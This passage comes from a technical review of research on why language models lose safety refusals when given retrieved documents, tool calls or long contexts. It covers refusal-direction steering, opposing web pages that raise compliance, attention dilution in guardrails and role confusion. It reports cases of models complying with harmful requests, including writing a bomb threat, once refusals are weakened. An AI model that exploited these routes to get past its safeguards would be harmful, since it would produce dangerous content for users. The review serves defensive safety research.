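This is 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70, but it would still be 0.71 for two completely unrelated directions, so the cosine is more informative.

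These cosines are much higher than most of those Joad and colleagues found between safety and non-safety refusals. One likely reason is that the matched questions remove differences in topic and phrasing that would otherwise lower the cosines. But matching could also add similarity. In the phone number example, both controls replace a person with an institution, so both directions would include that change even if it had nothing to do with refusing. Adding either direction raised refusals on the control questions, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma, so the similarity probably isn't all due to the controls.

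A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge questions correctly. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Another possible explanation is that the knowledge probe learned to spot invented names, which works very well for knowledge questions but doesn't help with safety ones.

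The difference between the two kinds became large only in the last few layers. There, the shared direction favoured words like "sorry", and the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal and then selects the reason for it. Some of the late increase may only reflect activations growing with depth, because the researchers did not rescale the differences for this measurement.

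None of these questions came with documents. Declining to answer about an imaginary person differs somewhat from declining after reading five paragraphs and finding nothing relevant, so we can't assume that RAG models represent the second kind of refusal in the same way. If they do, documents could lower the projection by supplying information, without changing how the model treats harm, and unhelpful documents could raise it. Gemma-7B would be a good model to check because it often declined answerable questions in An and colleagues' tests.

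### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether the refusal direction still controls such a model. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

When the model wrote its reasoning normally and was steered away from refusal only during the final answer, it complied with 39% of the requests, or 43% with a direction measured at the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the request. It complied with 70% under the same steering when the reasoning was left out, so the original reasoning evidently helped to keep the refusal in place. When the model wrote both its reasoning and its answer under steering, it complied with 94%.

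In the last condition, the researchers gave the model the reasoning it had written under steering but no longer changed its activations. The model complied with 48% of the requests, so the written text alone produced part of the effect, and the changed activations accounted for much of the rest.

These results come from one model, and the scores are somewhat noisy. The classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 sampled responses, so the gap between 39% and 43% means little, but the gaps between 39%, 70% and 94% are too large to be explained by classifier error. Matching stock phrases would have been much worse, since it caught only 36% of this model's refusals, although it agreed with human judgement on 90% of the clear cases among the models that Joad and colleagues studied. Without steering, the model's reasoning tended to mention ethical objections, but Yang and colleagues did not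 test which parts of the reasoning mattered by removing those passages to see whether refusals would drop.

The timing of a measurement therefore matters in studies of retrieval. In a model that answers at once, measuring at the last token of the prompt may be enough. In a reasoning model, retrieved documents might leave the activations at the end of the prompt unchanged and still affect the answer, for example if the reasoning starts to treat the request as a task of summarising sources. Detecting this effect would require measuring the projection again at the end of the reasoning.

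### What a lower projection under retrieval would mean

Suppose a harmful question's projection onto the refusal direction drops from 7 to 4 when a researcher adds retrieved documents to the prompt. If the direction has been shown to control refusal in that model and prompt format, the drop shows that retrieval has changed something that can affect whether the model refuses. The evidence would be stronger if the projection dropped most on the questions the model stopped refusing, and if irrelevant text of the same length didn't have the same effect. Testing the direction in that prompt format matters because researchers normally derive it from bare questions, not from RAG prompts.

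The drop would not show that it had caused the loss of refusal. One test is to put back exactly the missing amount:

x′ = x + (p₀ − p₁)r̂

where x is the activation with documents, p₀ the projection without documents and p₁ the projection with them. In the three-number example, this means adding 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.8, 0, 2.4). If refusals return, the missing projection is enough to account for their loss. But adding this direction can make models refuse yoga questions, so the researcher would also have to make the same addition to harmless questions with documents. If the model starts refusing those as well, the experiment has only shown again that the direction can force a refusal.

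A drop in the projection onto the refusal direction would do little to show which of the competing explanations is right. The projection could fall because too little information about the request reaches the final token, because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but something blocks the refusal. Separating the last two requires a measure of harmfulness that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses, and the usual refusal direction doesn't provide one.

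If the projection stayed the same while refusals disappeared, there would be several possible explanations. Retrieval might leave the refusal mechanism alone while something else, such as a stronger tendency to answer, outweighs it. The researcher might also have measured one of the directions with almost no influence on refusal, or measured before the model began to reason.

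## The view that relevant documents activate stored knowledge

In some of the unsafe answers that An and colleagues read, the harmful detail did not appear in the Wikipedia paragraphs, so the model must have supplied it. Based on this observation, one explanation for why the model fails to refuse is that a document about a dangerous subject activates what the model already knows about it, while the surrounding prompt asks for an answer from sources. On this account, the model then treats the request as a routine task of answering from documents and writes the answer partly from memory.

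The explanation needs both the stored knowledge and the change of task. Models know a good deal about dangerous subjects and still refuse bare questions about them, so knowledge alone doesn't end a refusal. An and colleagues suspect that the change of task does, because safety training may not have covered the new task and helpfulness may then take priority. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this kind of failure "mismatched generalisation", where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover.

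If this view is correct, even a page that warns against an act should weaken refusals, as should a page that explains how to do it, because both are about the same subject. A page about something else should not weaken them.

### Pages that oppose the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), who also wrote *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this prediction in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* with a framework called AgentReveal. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and searched for real web pages related to each. GPT-4 rated every page from 1 to 5 on relevance to the request and on stance, where a stance of 1 means the page opposes the request and 5 means it supplies what the request asks for. The researchers kept pages with a relevance of at least 3, up to one per stance level for each request, which left 1,405 pages. They saved copies so that every model saw the same text.

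Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then received the requests. In the main condition, the model fetched the page with a tool right after reading the harmful request. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows the average scores.

| Model | No page | Opposing page | All on-topic pages | Off-topic page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.64 | 3.22 | 1.84 |
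| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.45 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.65 | 3.07 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | 2.64 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 1.36 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | 2.74 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.05 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.25 | 2.66 | 1.72 |

Pages that opposed the request raised the average from 1.80 to 2.25, about half of the full rise to 2.66. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote one after reading a safety guide on handling threats to a building. Nawal and colleagues call this effect the Safe Source Paradox. They describe it as a 25% increase, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1.

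The other four stance levels averaged 2.73, 2.71, 2.71 and 2.91. Pages that only discussed a subject did nearly as much damage as pages that supplied most of what the request asked for, which is consistent with the subject mattering more than the usable content.

The comparison between stance levels doesn't isolate stance, because each level uses different pages, which also vary in length, source and vocabulary. Many of the disagreements when people checked the ratings were over pages that had a defensive tone but also contained practical detail.

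The effect of opposing pages was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, but its size is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rise calculated from the averages is 0.70, which is outside the published 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.59. The other three Qwen models have the same mismatch.

A quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, which the models often reproduced anyway. Those requests scored 3.14 without a page and 3.30 with one. The rise was larger in every other category, and largest for cybercrime, at 1.50 points.

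Nawal and colleagues also tested six larger models, most of them closed and none of them a current frontier model. Opposing pages raised the scores of o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.07, GPT-4 by 0.09, DeepSeek-V3 by 0.22, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.39, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.61. These figures exclude copyright, where opposing pages lowered the scores of four of the six models by between 1.75 and 3.38 points. The researchers say they excluded it because opposing pages on copyright usually discuss enforcement rather than the requested work, so they aren't really on topic. That is plausible, but the averages for the open models do include copyright, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. For at least three of the six models, the effect is too small for topical activation to be doing much harm.

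### Pages on another subject

To test the other half of the prediction, the researchers replaced the relevant pages with pages about ATM malware, an illegal drug or a Linux vulnerability, and checked that these were unrelated to the request. The average score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. Most of the replacement pages were also about dangerous subjects, so dangerous material in the context weakened refusals only when it matched the request.

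Another test supports the same view. Nawal and colleagues replaced each relevant page with a 400-word summary that kept the subject but dropped most of the wording. Across six models, the increase over the no-page score fell from 0.92 to 0.58, so nearly two-thirds of the effect remained.

But the off-topic result has another possible explanation. The prompt included an instruction to answer based on the page. If the page is about a Linux vulnerability and the request is for a defamatory article, the model may reply that the page doesn't help. The judge would give this reply a low score, even though the model hasn't refused on safety grounds.

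Models often decline factual questions they could answer when the retrieved document doesn't help. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave three large models one document at a time. A relevant document supported the answer, a distracting one covered a similar subject but didn't support the answer, and a random one came from a search for a different question. On trivia questions that Gemma3-27B could answer unaided, it answered only 1.7% correctly when given a random document and declined 97.6%. The base version, which had no chat training, still answered 89.4% correctly and declined only 3.8%. Chat training had evidently made the model decline when its document was useless, even if it knew the answer. Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next did so less often, and still answered 38.8% and 33.9% correctly.

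If the models in AgentReveal behaved similarly, the 1.72 would partly reflect a lack of information, and the off-topic pages might even have weakened safety refusals without anyone noticing. Another condition makes this less likely. Six models fetched a Wikipedia article about bicycles before receiving the harmful request, with no instruction to use the article. They averaged about 1.74, compared with 1.80 for the same models without a page. The unrelated page and the tool call therefore had little effect by themselves, even when nothing prompted the model to complain about the page.

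Nawal and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite each opposing page, replacing the words tied to the harmful subject with neutral placeholders but keeping the warnings and sentence structure. They measured the probability that the answer would begin with a token that typically starts a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "I'm".

| Context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
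| Opposing page, subject masked | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

This is the closest the study comes to a causal test of the subject matter, and the differences are large. They also rule out the warnings as the main cause, since the masked pages kept the warnings. But the first token is a poor measure of a safety refusal. The study's list of refusal tokens includes "I" and "As", which begin many other sentences. A model answering from a page may begin with "Based on", which lowers the probability of "I" whether or not the model goes on to refuse. With a masked or unrelated page, "I'm sorry, but the page doesn't mention this" would count as a refusal.

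The researchers also chose cases in which the opposing page had already raised the harmfulness score, so the selection itself guaranteed some drop in refusals. They report using 50 such cases per model, but elsewhere they count only 26 and 28 in the same pool of 100 requests. Scoring the complete answers, and counting safety refusals separately from "not in the document" replies, would be more convincing.

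### Where the harmful detail comes from

Nawal and colleagues compared the answers with the pages in those 26 and 28 cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o scored the pages' text at 2.35 and the answers at 4.15. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 1.93 and 4.29. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear in the corresponding page.

They also asked each model for the same material with no page and with its tendency to refuse removed, as a sample of what it already knew. They then measured the overlap between texts as

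J = (words in both texts) / (words in either text)

The smaller model's answers had an average overlap of 0.20 with this sample and 0.13 with the page, and the larger model's had 0.34 and 0.14. The comparison covered only 14 and 11 cases, and two responses to the same request will share vocabulary whatever their source, just as two threat letters resemble each other more than either resembles an evacuation guide. Still, the gap in harmfulness between the pages and the answers makes it fairly clear that the models weren't just copying.

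It doesn't follow that the page activated the knowledge. In these 14 and 11 cases, the unrestricted model produced harmful material without a page, so the knowledge was already accessible and the refusal was blocking it. Anything that removed the refusal would have led to an answer from memory. We therefore can't tell from the source of the text whether the page called up knowledge or only stopped the model from refusing.

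A better test is whether opposing pages do more damage when the model has more knowledge to activate. The researchers divided the 100 requests by whether the unrestricted model's answer scored at least 3. With an opposing page, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 4.15 on the requests that met this threshold and 2.25 on the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.73 and 2.40. But some of this difference existed without any page. After adjustment for the no-page score, the correlation between the unrestricted score and the score with an opposing page was 0.36 for the larger model and only 0.12 for the smaller one.

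The smaller model also shows a pattern that the view wouldn't predict. Opposing pages raised its score on 15.6% of the requests it could answer when unrestricted, but on 34.5% of the others. Nawal and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, because the first group already had higher scores without a page and so had less room to rise. That may be right, but the percentages imply that 19 of the 26 increases came on requests for which the unrestricted model had failed to produce a harmful answer. Perhaps the page gave the model access to knowledge it couldn't otherwise reach, which would be the strongest form of activation, or perhaps the page supplied some of the content. The counts need checking before anyone relies on them, because the same percentages imply 7 increases in the first group, while the overlap comparison lists 14.

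### Copying and recall inside the network

AgentReveal measured only outputs, so evidence of activation inside a network has to come from other work, mostly on factual questions. A typical experiment tells the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital. Answering "London" shows that the model copied from the context, while answering "Warsaw" shows that it recalled a stored fact.

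*DySCO* (2026) describes "retrieval heads", attention heads that specialise in copying and usually make up less than 5% of a model's heads. As the model writes a token, a retrieval head puts most of its attention on an earlier occurrence of the same token. Researchers find these heads by hiding an answer in a long irrelevant text and measuring how much of the answer each head copies. But *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that this method can miss heads that help a model paraphrase, and that the heads it finds often don't carry over to other domains.

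Recall seems to depend more on the feed-forward blocks. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, summarise earlier work in which blocks in the middle layers process the subject of a question and the answer forms in later layers. Their own measurements on models from four families are consistent with this, since the preference for the copied or the recalled answer became clear only in the second half of the network. They also cite a 2025 finding by Li, Chen and Tong that "context heads" and "memory heads" can swap roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Researchers therefore can't monitor a fixed set of heads to tell whether a harmful answer draws on the retrieved text or on memory.

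The balance between copying and recall also depends heavily on wording. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in one question format, but gave it 95% of the time when the question was replaced with a sentence to complete that began "Of course". The wording of a RAG prompt could plausibly have effects of similar size, which is a reason to hold it constant in any comparison.

In a test that comes close to the situation with opposing pages, Fouilhé and colleagues inserted Wikipedia text about the country in question, with the capital's name removed. If on-topic text activates stored knowledge, this should make the memorised capital more likely. They report in the main text that such passages suppressed the copied answer as they grew longer, but in an appendix they describe the passages as having no apparent influence. The test also used only the old Pythia models, so it is weak evidence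 for either view.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, intervened in three models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. For thousands of facts, they wrote two sentences that contained the same wrong answer. The relevant sentence stated it as a fact about the subject, and the irrelevant one mentioned it in passing. As with the refusal direction, they took a difference of mean activations. They subtracted the mean for the relevant sentences from the mean for the irrelevant ones, multiplied the result by a strength α, and added it to the model's activations. A positive α should make the model disregard the context and recall the stored answer, and a negative α should make it copy. Copying was much easier to produce. An α of −3 was enough, worked at several positions in the prompt and barely affected fluency. Recall took an α of +30, which worked only at the tokens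 of the wrong answer and made the text much less fluent. With this intervention, Gemma2-2B went from almost never giving the true answer to giving it for 66% of the questions in one dataset.

These results are hard to reconcile with the activation view, because they suggest that relevant text makes a model rely less on what it has stored. Instructions to copy from the context whenever possible contributed to this. The wrong sentence also supplied an alternative to the stored answer, whereas a guide to evacuating a building contains no alternative to a threat letter and so may not interfere with stored knowledge in the same way.

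Yeh and Li offer some evidence that stored knowledge plays a role. They compared the final prompt token's activations with and without documents. Relevant documents changed the final-layer activations only a little, while random documents changed them a lot. In Llama 4, the activations with relevant documents started far from those without documents and moved back towards them in the later layers. Yeh and Li conclude that the later layers rely increasingly on stored knowledge.

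But the last token's final-layer vector largely determines the next word, so two prompts that lead to the same answer will produce similar vectors, whether the answer came from the documents or from stored knowledge. The result also doesn't extend easily to harmful requests, because if relevant documents leave a model close to its no-document state, a model that refuses without documents should keep refusing with them.

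The distracting documents in this study resemble opposing pages more closely, because they share the question's subject but don't support the answer. On trivia questions that each model could answer unaided, they reduced correct answers to 8.5% for Gemma3-27B, 34.7% for Llama 4 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Next. On-topic text without the answer therefore made all three models use their knowledge less, which is evidence against activation as a general rule. However, some of these documents contained misleading claims. Trivia questions also have one correct answer, while a model can write a persuasive speech in many ways, and refusal may work differently from answering trivia.

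### The task of answering from a page

The other part of the view concerns the task. AgentReveal compared four ways of presenting a request, with these average harmfulness scores:

- the request alone (1.80)
- the page pasted into the prompt, followed by the request (2.47)
- the page fetched in one turn for a harmless reason, and the request made in the next turn (2.44)
- the request and the page's address together, so that the model fetched the page in order to answer (2.66)

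Most of the rise occurred when the page was just text in the prompt, so using a tool isn't essential. But every version with an on-topic page also told the model to base its answer on that page. The bicycle test dropped this instruction but also changed the subject, so no condition paired a relevant page with a request that didn't refer to it. Testing that combination would show whether a relevant page is enough to weaken refusals or whether the instruction to use it matters more.

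In seven of the eight models, scores were higher when the fetch and the harmful request came in the same turn than when they came in separate turns. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has started to act on it by fetching a page. The gap of 0.22 is about a quarter of the total rise. Of the six larger models, five scored 0.04 to 0.31 higher when the two came together, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37 lower.

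The researchers tested several alternatives on six of the open models, using the pages that most directly supplied what the requests asked for. Separating the fetch from the request lowered the score by 0.29. Adding a harmless exchange before the usual combined request lowered it by only 0.10, so an extra turn explains at most part of the benefit. Adding another turn between the fetch and the request lowered the score by a further 0.11, and a second added turn had almost no further effect. In a separate check, pasting a page formatted to look like tool output still gave lower scores than a real fetch in eight of nine models. Separating the steps raised accuracy on harmless trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, so poorer reading doesn't explain the lower scores.

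These controls do not account for the order of the text. With a same-turn fetch, the request comes before the page, so the model can process the page in light of the request. In the pasted and two-turn versions, the page comes first, and those two versions scored almost the same. The order also changes how much text separates the harmful request from the start of the answer. Pasting the page after the request, with no tool call, would show whether the extra harm comes from fetching or from the position of the request.

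## The view that long context dilutes the harmful request

Another explanation for lost refusals is simply that the input is longer. When an agent fetches a page after reading a harmful request, the whole page sits between the request and the start of the answer. An attention head's weights sum to one, so every document token takes some weight from the rest of the input. If the tokens that should trigger a refusal get too little weight, the model may not refuse.

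On this view, random text should weaken refusals about as much as relevant text of the same length. Longer text should weaken them more, and repeating the request just before the answer should help restore them.

### How much attention a short request keeps

A head gives every token a score. A token's weight is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Suppose a request has n tokens, the documents have m tokens, and the head scores every request token higher than every document token by the same amount, a. The request's share of the attention is then

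share = n·eᵃ / (n·eᵃ + m)

With 20 request tokens and an advantage of 2, n·eᵃ is about 148. Against 200 document tokens, the request gets 148/348, or about 42%, of the head's attention. The table shows how this share changes with document length and the request's advantage.

| Document tokens | Request's share, a = 2 | Request's share, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 7% | 60% |
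| 20,000 | 0.7% | 13% |

Length therefore matters much less for a head that attends selectively. To keep half of its attention on the request, a head needs an advantage of ln(m/n), which is 4.6 for 2,000 document tokens and 6.9 for 20,000. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required advantage by only 2.3.

Real heads also give weight to the chat template, and their attention scores vary from token to token. Information about the request can reach the last token indirectly, through other tokens in earlier layers. A small share of attention in one head therefore doesn't mean that the network has lost the information about the request.

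### Safety classifiers miss short passages in long texts

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) has the most detailed measurements, but they are of guardrails (safety classifiers like Llama Guard 2) rather than chat models.

The researchers took short passages with safety labels from 17 benchmarks and placed each in neutral Wikipedia text, for a total of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 models, which they count as 15 guardrails because two have both a strict and a loose setting. On average, the models caught 76% of the unsafe passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest, while their accuracy on safe passages hardly changed. The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero, partly because many of its outputs no longer followed the required format.

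Adding filler makes the text longer and the unsafe passage a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a 51-point drop with neutral filler, so most of the loss seems to come from the passage's shrinking share. The split is approximate because hundreds of copies of one passage are an unusual input and give the classifier many chances to detect it.

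In six of the models, the researchers measured how the last token, where the verdict forms, divided its attention between the unsafe passage, the filler and everything else. Between the shortest text and the longest, which was 128 times longer, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the filler's share rose. The passage's share of the words fell far more, as expected if some heads attend selectively to the passage. The 5% of heads that attended most to it supplied 28 to 52% of all the attention it received. When the text was lengthened with copies of the unsafe passage instead of filler, attention to unsafe text did not fall.

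To link attention to the verdict, the researchers used the margin

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

This margin shrank as neutral filler increased. After adjustment for length, attention to the passage correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin correlated with detection at 0.83. These correlations come from only six models at eight lengths each, and the researchers say they do not establish strict causality.

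Two interventions provide better evidence. When the classifiers had access to only the unsafe passage and the template, detection in the longer texts rose from 48% to 70%. When they had access to the same amount of random filler instead, it fell to 24%. The researchers also multiplied the last token's attention to the unsafe passage by eight in the most selective 5% of heads, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. So attention in those heads influences the classification. But although the factor of eight exceeded the average fall in attention, the boost recovered much less detection than removing the filler did. The rest of the loss must arise in other heads or at earlier tokens.

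Chen and colleagues used these findings to develop two fixes that need no retraining. One splits the text into chunks, classifies each separately and flags the whole text if any chunk looks unsafe. The other sharpens attention in the selective heads by dividing their scores by a number below one. Dividing by 0.5 raises the request's advantage from 2 to 4, which increases its share against 2,000 document tokens from 7% to 35%. The researchers chose the settings according to the length and type of text. On test passages, chunking raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed passages and false alarms, from 65 to 82, and sharpening raised it to 76. The classifiers also wrongly flagged more safe texts, up from 17% to 29% with chunking and 22% with sharpening. Fixed 64-word chunks would have led them to flag 75% of the safe texts at the longest length.

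These results are hard to apply to refusals. A guardrail has to find an unsafe passage that could be anywhere in the text, whereas a chat model receives the harmful request as the user's question and can't answer without using it. An and colleagues' models answered the questions, so information about the request was reaching the output. For dilution to explain the missing refusals, it would have to weaken the heads that lead to refusal more than the heads that let the model carry out the request.

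A comparison in *LongGuard* is slight evidence that chat models have a weaker version of the guardrails' mechanism, though it did not involve any refusals. The heads that favoured unsafe text largely existed before guardrail training, including in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from which three of the guardrails derive. At the longest length, the guardrails' most selective heads gave unsafe passages 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the original models' did.

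### Long inputs to chat models

Most chat models keep refusing an explicit harmful request even in a very long text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this as a control condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They inserted 100 harmful requests word for word into filler and gave them to 15 models. The average safety score was 100% with no filler, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000, which is far more text than five Wikipedia paragraphs. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%, while GPT-5.2 and two Claude models stayed at 100%. Only answers with the highest possible harm rating counted as unsafe, so partial compliance could have increased unnoticed.

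At still greater lengths, refusal rates can rise or fall. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks followed by random tokens. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's final rate as 10%, but the results section reports that the rate fell only by half. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle.

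Dilution doesn't predict an increase in refusals, although the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused the increase. Grok 4 Fast also scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so its drop in refusals may be part of a general breakdown.

Agents that examine images provide better evidence for dilution. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested eleven multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The models could zoom in, tag objects, read text in the image or run code. With these tools, every model refused fewer harmful requests. The share they failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

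Among requests that a model had refused without tools, it complied more often when it made more tool calls. But the models chose how many calls to make, and a model that is about to refuse has little need to call a tool first. The extra calls may therefore be a sign that the model was already going to comply, rather than the reason it did.

Repeating the request is a better test. Takehi and colleagues inserted the original request and image again just before the final answer, and every model then refused more often. They report that failures fell by 7.6% on average. If that figure is relative, like several others in the paper, the drop is about 2.9 points, or half of the increase caused by tools. Dilution predicts this improvement, but the repetition could also serve as a reminder to judge the request again, even if the model had never lost track of it.

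In another test, the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged. Failure rates were almost identical with the real and fake tools, at 34.0% and 34.2%. This suggests that what the tool returned mattered little, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length, since both versions added an image to the context. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with dilution. Much of the change in refusal is already present when a tool is merely available, before the model has any instruction to act and before there is any tool output to dilute the request.

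*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that as a generative model's reasoning grew longer, attention to the harmful tokens fell relative to attention to harmless tokens in the same prompt. Dilution alone can't explain this change. The attention weights within a head sum to one, so adding text reduces both groups' weights by the same factor and would leave their ratio unchanged. The attention scores must therefore have shifted as the reasoning went on.

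### Documents with and without the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed RAG-Safety-Bench to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, and tested five open models on 346 of them. Each model faced each question under four conditions:

- no documents
- one document that contained at least part of the answer
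- usually three documents on the same topic, without the answer
- usually three random documents on harmless subjects

The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the harmful information the researchers were looking for.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On-topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
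| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three safety classifiers also labeled each response as harmful or not, and the majority label counted. Every model gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses no more often than they did with no documents. Phi's rate rose slightly, and Qwen's rose more clearly.

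These results are the opposite of what dilution by length predicts. The random documents may have been shorter than the on-topic ones, which would make comparing them less fair. In the paper's sample question, the random documents had about 8,300 characters and the on-topic ones about 33,900. But the document with the answer had only about 9,200, so the most harmful condition and the safest one had contexts of similar length.

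A bigger problem is that a model may decline simply because the documents don't contain the answer. The prompts with documents told the models to use only those documents, while the prompt without documents told them to use their own knowledge. Missing answers may also have affected Nawal and colleagues' results with off-topic pages.

The models generally refused for lack of information more often with on-topic documents than with none, and most often with random documents. On one question about causing fatal accidents, Phi refused on safety grounds when it had no documents, but with random documents its only stated reason was that they covered gardening and plants and didn't mention the subject.

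The low harm rate with random documents therefore doesn't show that the safety refusal was intact. Dilution could have weakened it without raising the harm rate, because the documents didn't contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone is not enough to make the models unsafe. The experiment supports that conclusion about the models' output under these instructions, but not about the refusal mechanism.

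When the documents contain the answer, some of the increase must come from models that would have answered before but didn't know how. On harmless questions, the same models answered fewer than 10% correctly without documents and more than 82% when a document contained the answer. Qwen's rise from 15.9% to 82.9%, for example, combines the effect of better information with any loss of refusal.

The subject of the documents still mattered in Qwen's response to another question. Qwen said that the documents lacked the information whether they were on-topic or random, but it went on to answer from its own knowledge only when they were on-topic. This is only one case, but the bicycle article that Nawal and colleagues used also had little effect on compliance, even though the prompt didn't tell the models to use it. The lack of an answer in random text is therefore probably not the only reason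 it looks safe.

### Why more documents can still do more harm

An and colleagues found that adding more retrieved paragraphs tended to produce more unsafe answers. Dilution could explain this, but so could the paragraphs' content, since they were search results for the harmful question. Each one added length as well as material on the subject, and made the model less likely to decline for lack of an answer. Random documents add only length. The two findings are compatible if relevance accounts for most of the increase in unsafe answers and a few thousand extra tokens have little effect.

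*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these factors at typical RAG lengths by adding five Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries. The additions changed the verdicts of five guardrail classifiers in 10.9% of cases on average, and about 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Adding just one document caused most of the changes, so the researchers concluded that length was unlikely to be the main cause.

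This argument is weaker than it seems, because dilution can also have most of its effect with the first document. In the simple formula, a request of 20 tokens with an advantage of 2 starts with all the attention. One document of 250 tokens cuts its share to 37%, a drop of 63 points, and four more cut it to 11%, a further drop of 26 points.

Random documents are more informative. They changed fewer of the classifiers' verdicts on queries than relevant documents did in three of the models, and more in the other two. She and her colleagues therefore also doubt that relevance is the main cause.

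Length alone poorly explains lost refusals in ordinary RAG prompts. It is a more plausible explanation for agents that accumulate many tool outputs and for guardrails that check long texts, where the repetition control supports it.

A different version of dilution could explain why relevance matters. Attention heads that respond to a dangerous subject may also give high scores to documents about that subject. Suppose the request has a score advantage of 5 over 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and receives 60% of the attention. If documents about the same subject reduced that advantage to 2, the request's share would fall to 7% at the same length.

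This version predicts much the same behaviour as the view that relevant documents activate stored knowledge, so measuring harmful answers alone can't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them would require measuring attention to the request in a chat model, with relevant and random documents of equal length. The guardrail evidence counts mildly against this version, because Chen and colleagues found that detection was 1.7 to 4.5 points better with filler related to the unsafe passage than with random filler. But a classifier may treat related text as further evidence of danger, while a chat model may treat it as material for an answer.

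## The view that retrieved text is taken for an instruction

A third view, alongside activation and dilution, concerns how much authority the model gives a retrieved document. Role tags are supposed to settle this, but Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking mostly from how a text is written and much less from the tags. A model may therefore give a sentence on a web page a user's authority if it reads like a user's request, or accept it as a conclusion the model has already reached if it reads like the model's private reasoning. They call this *role confusion*.

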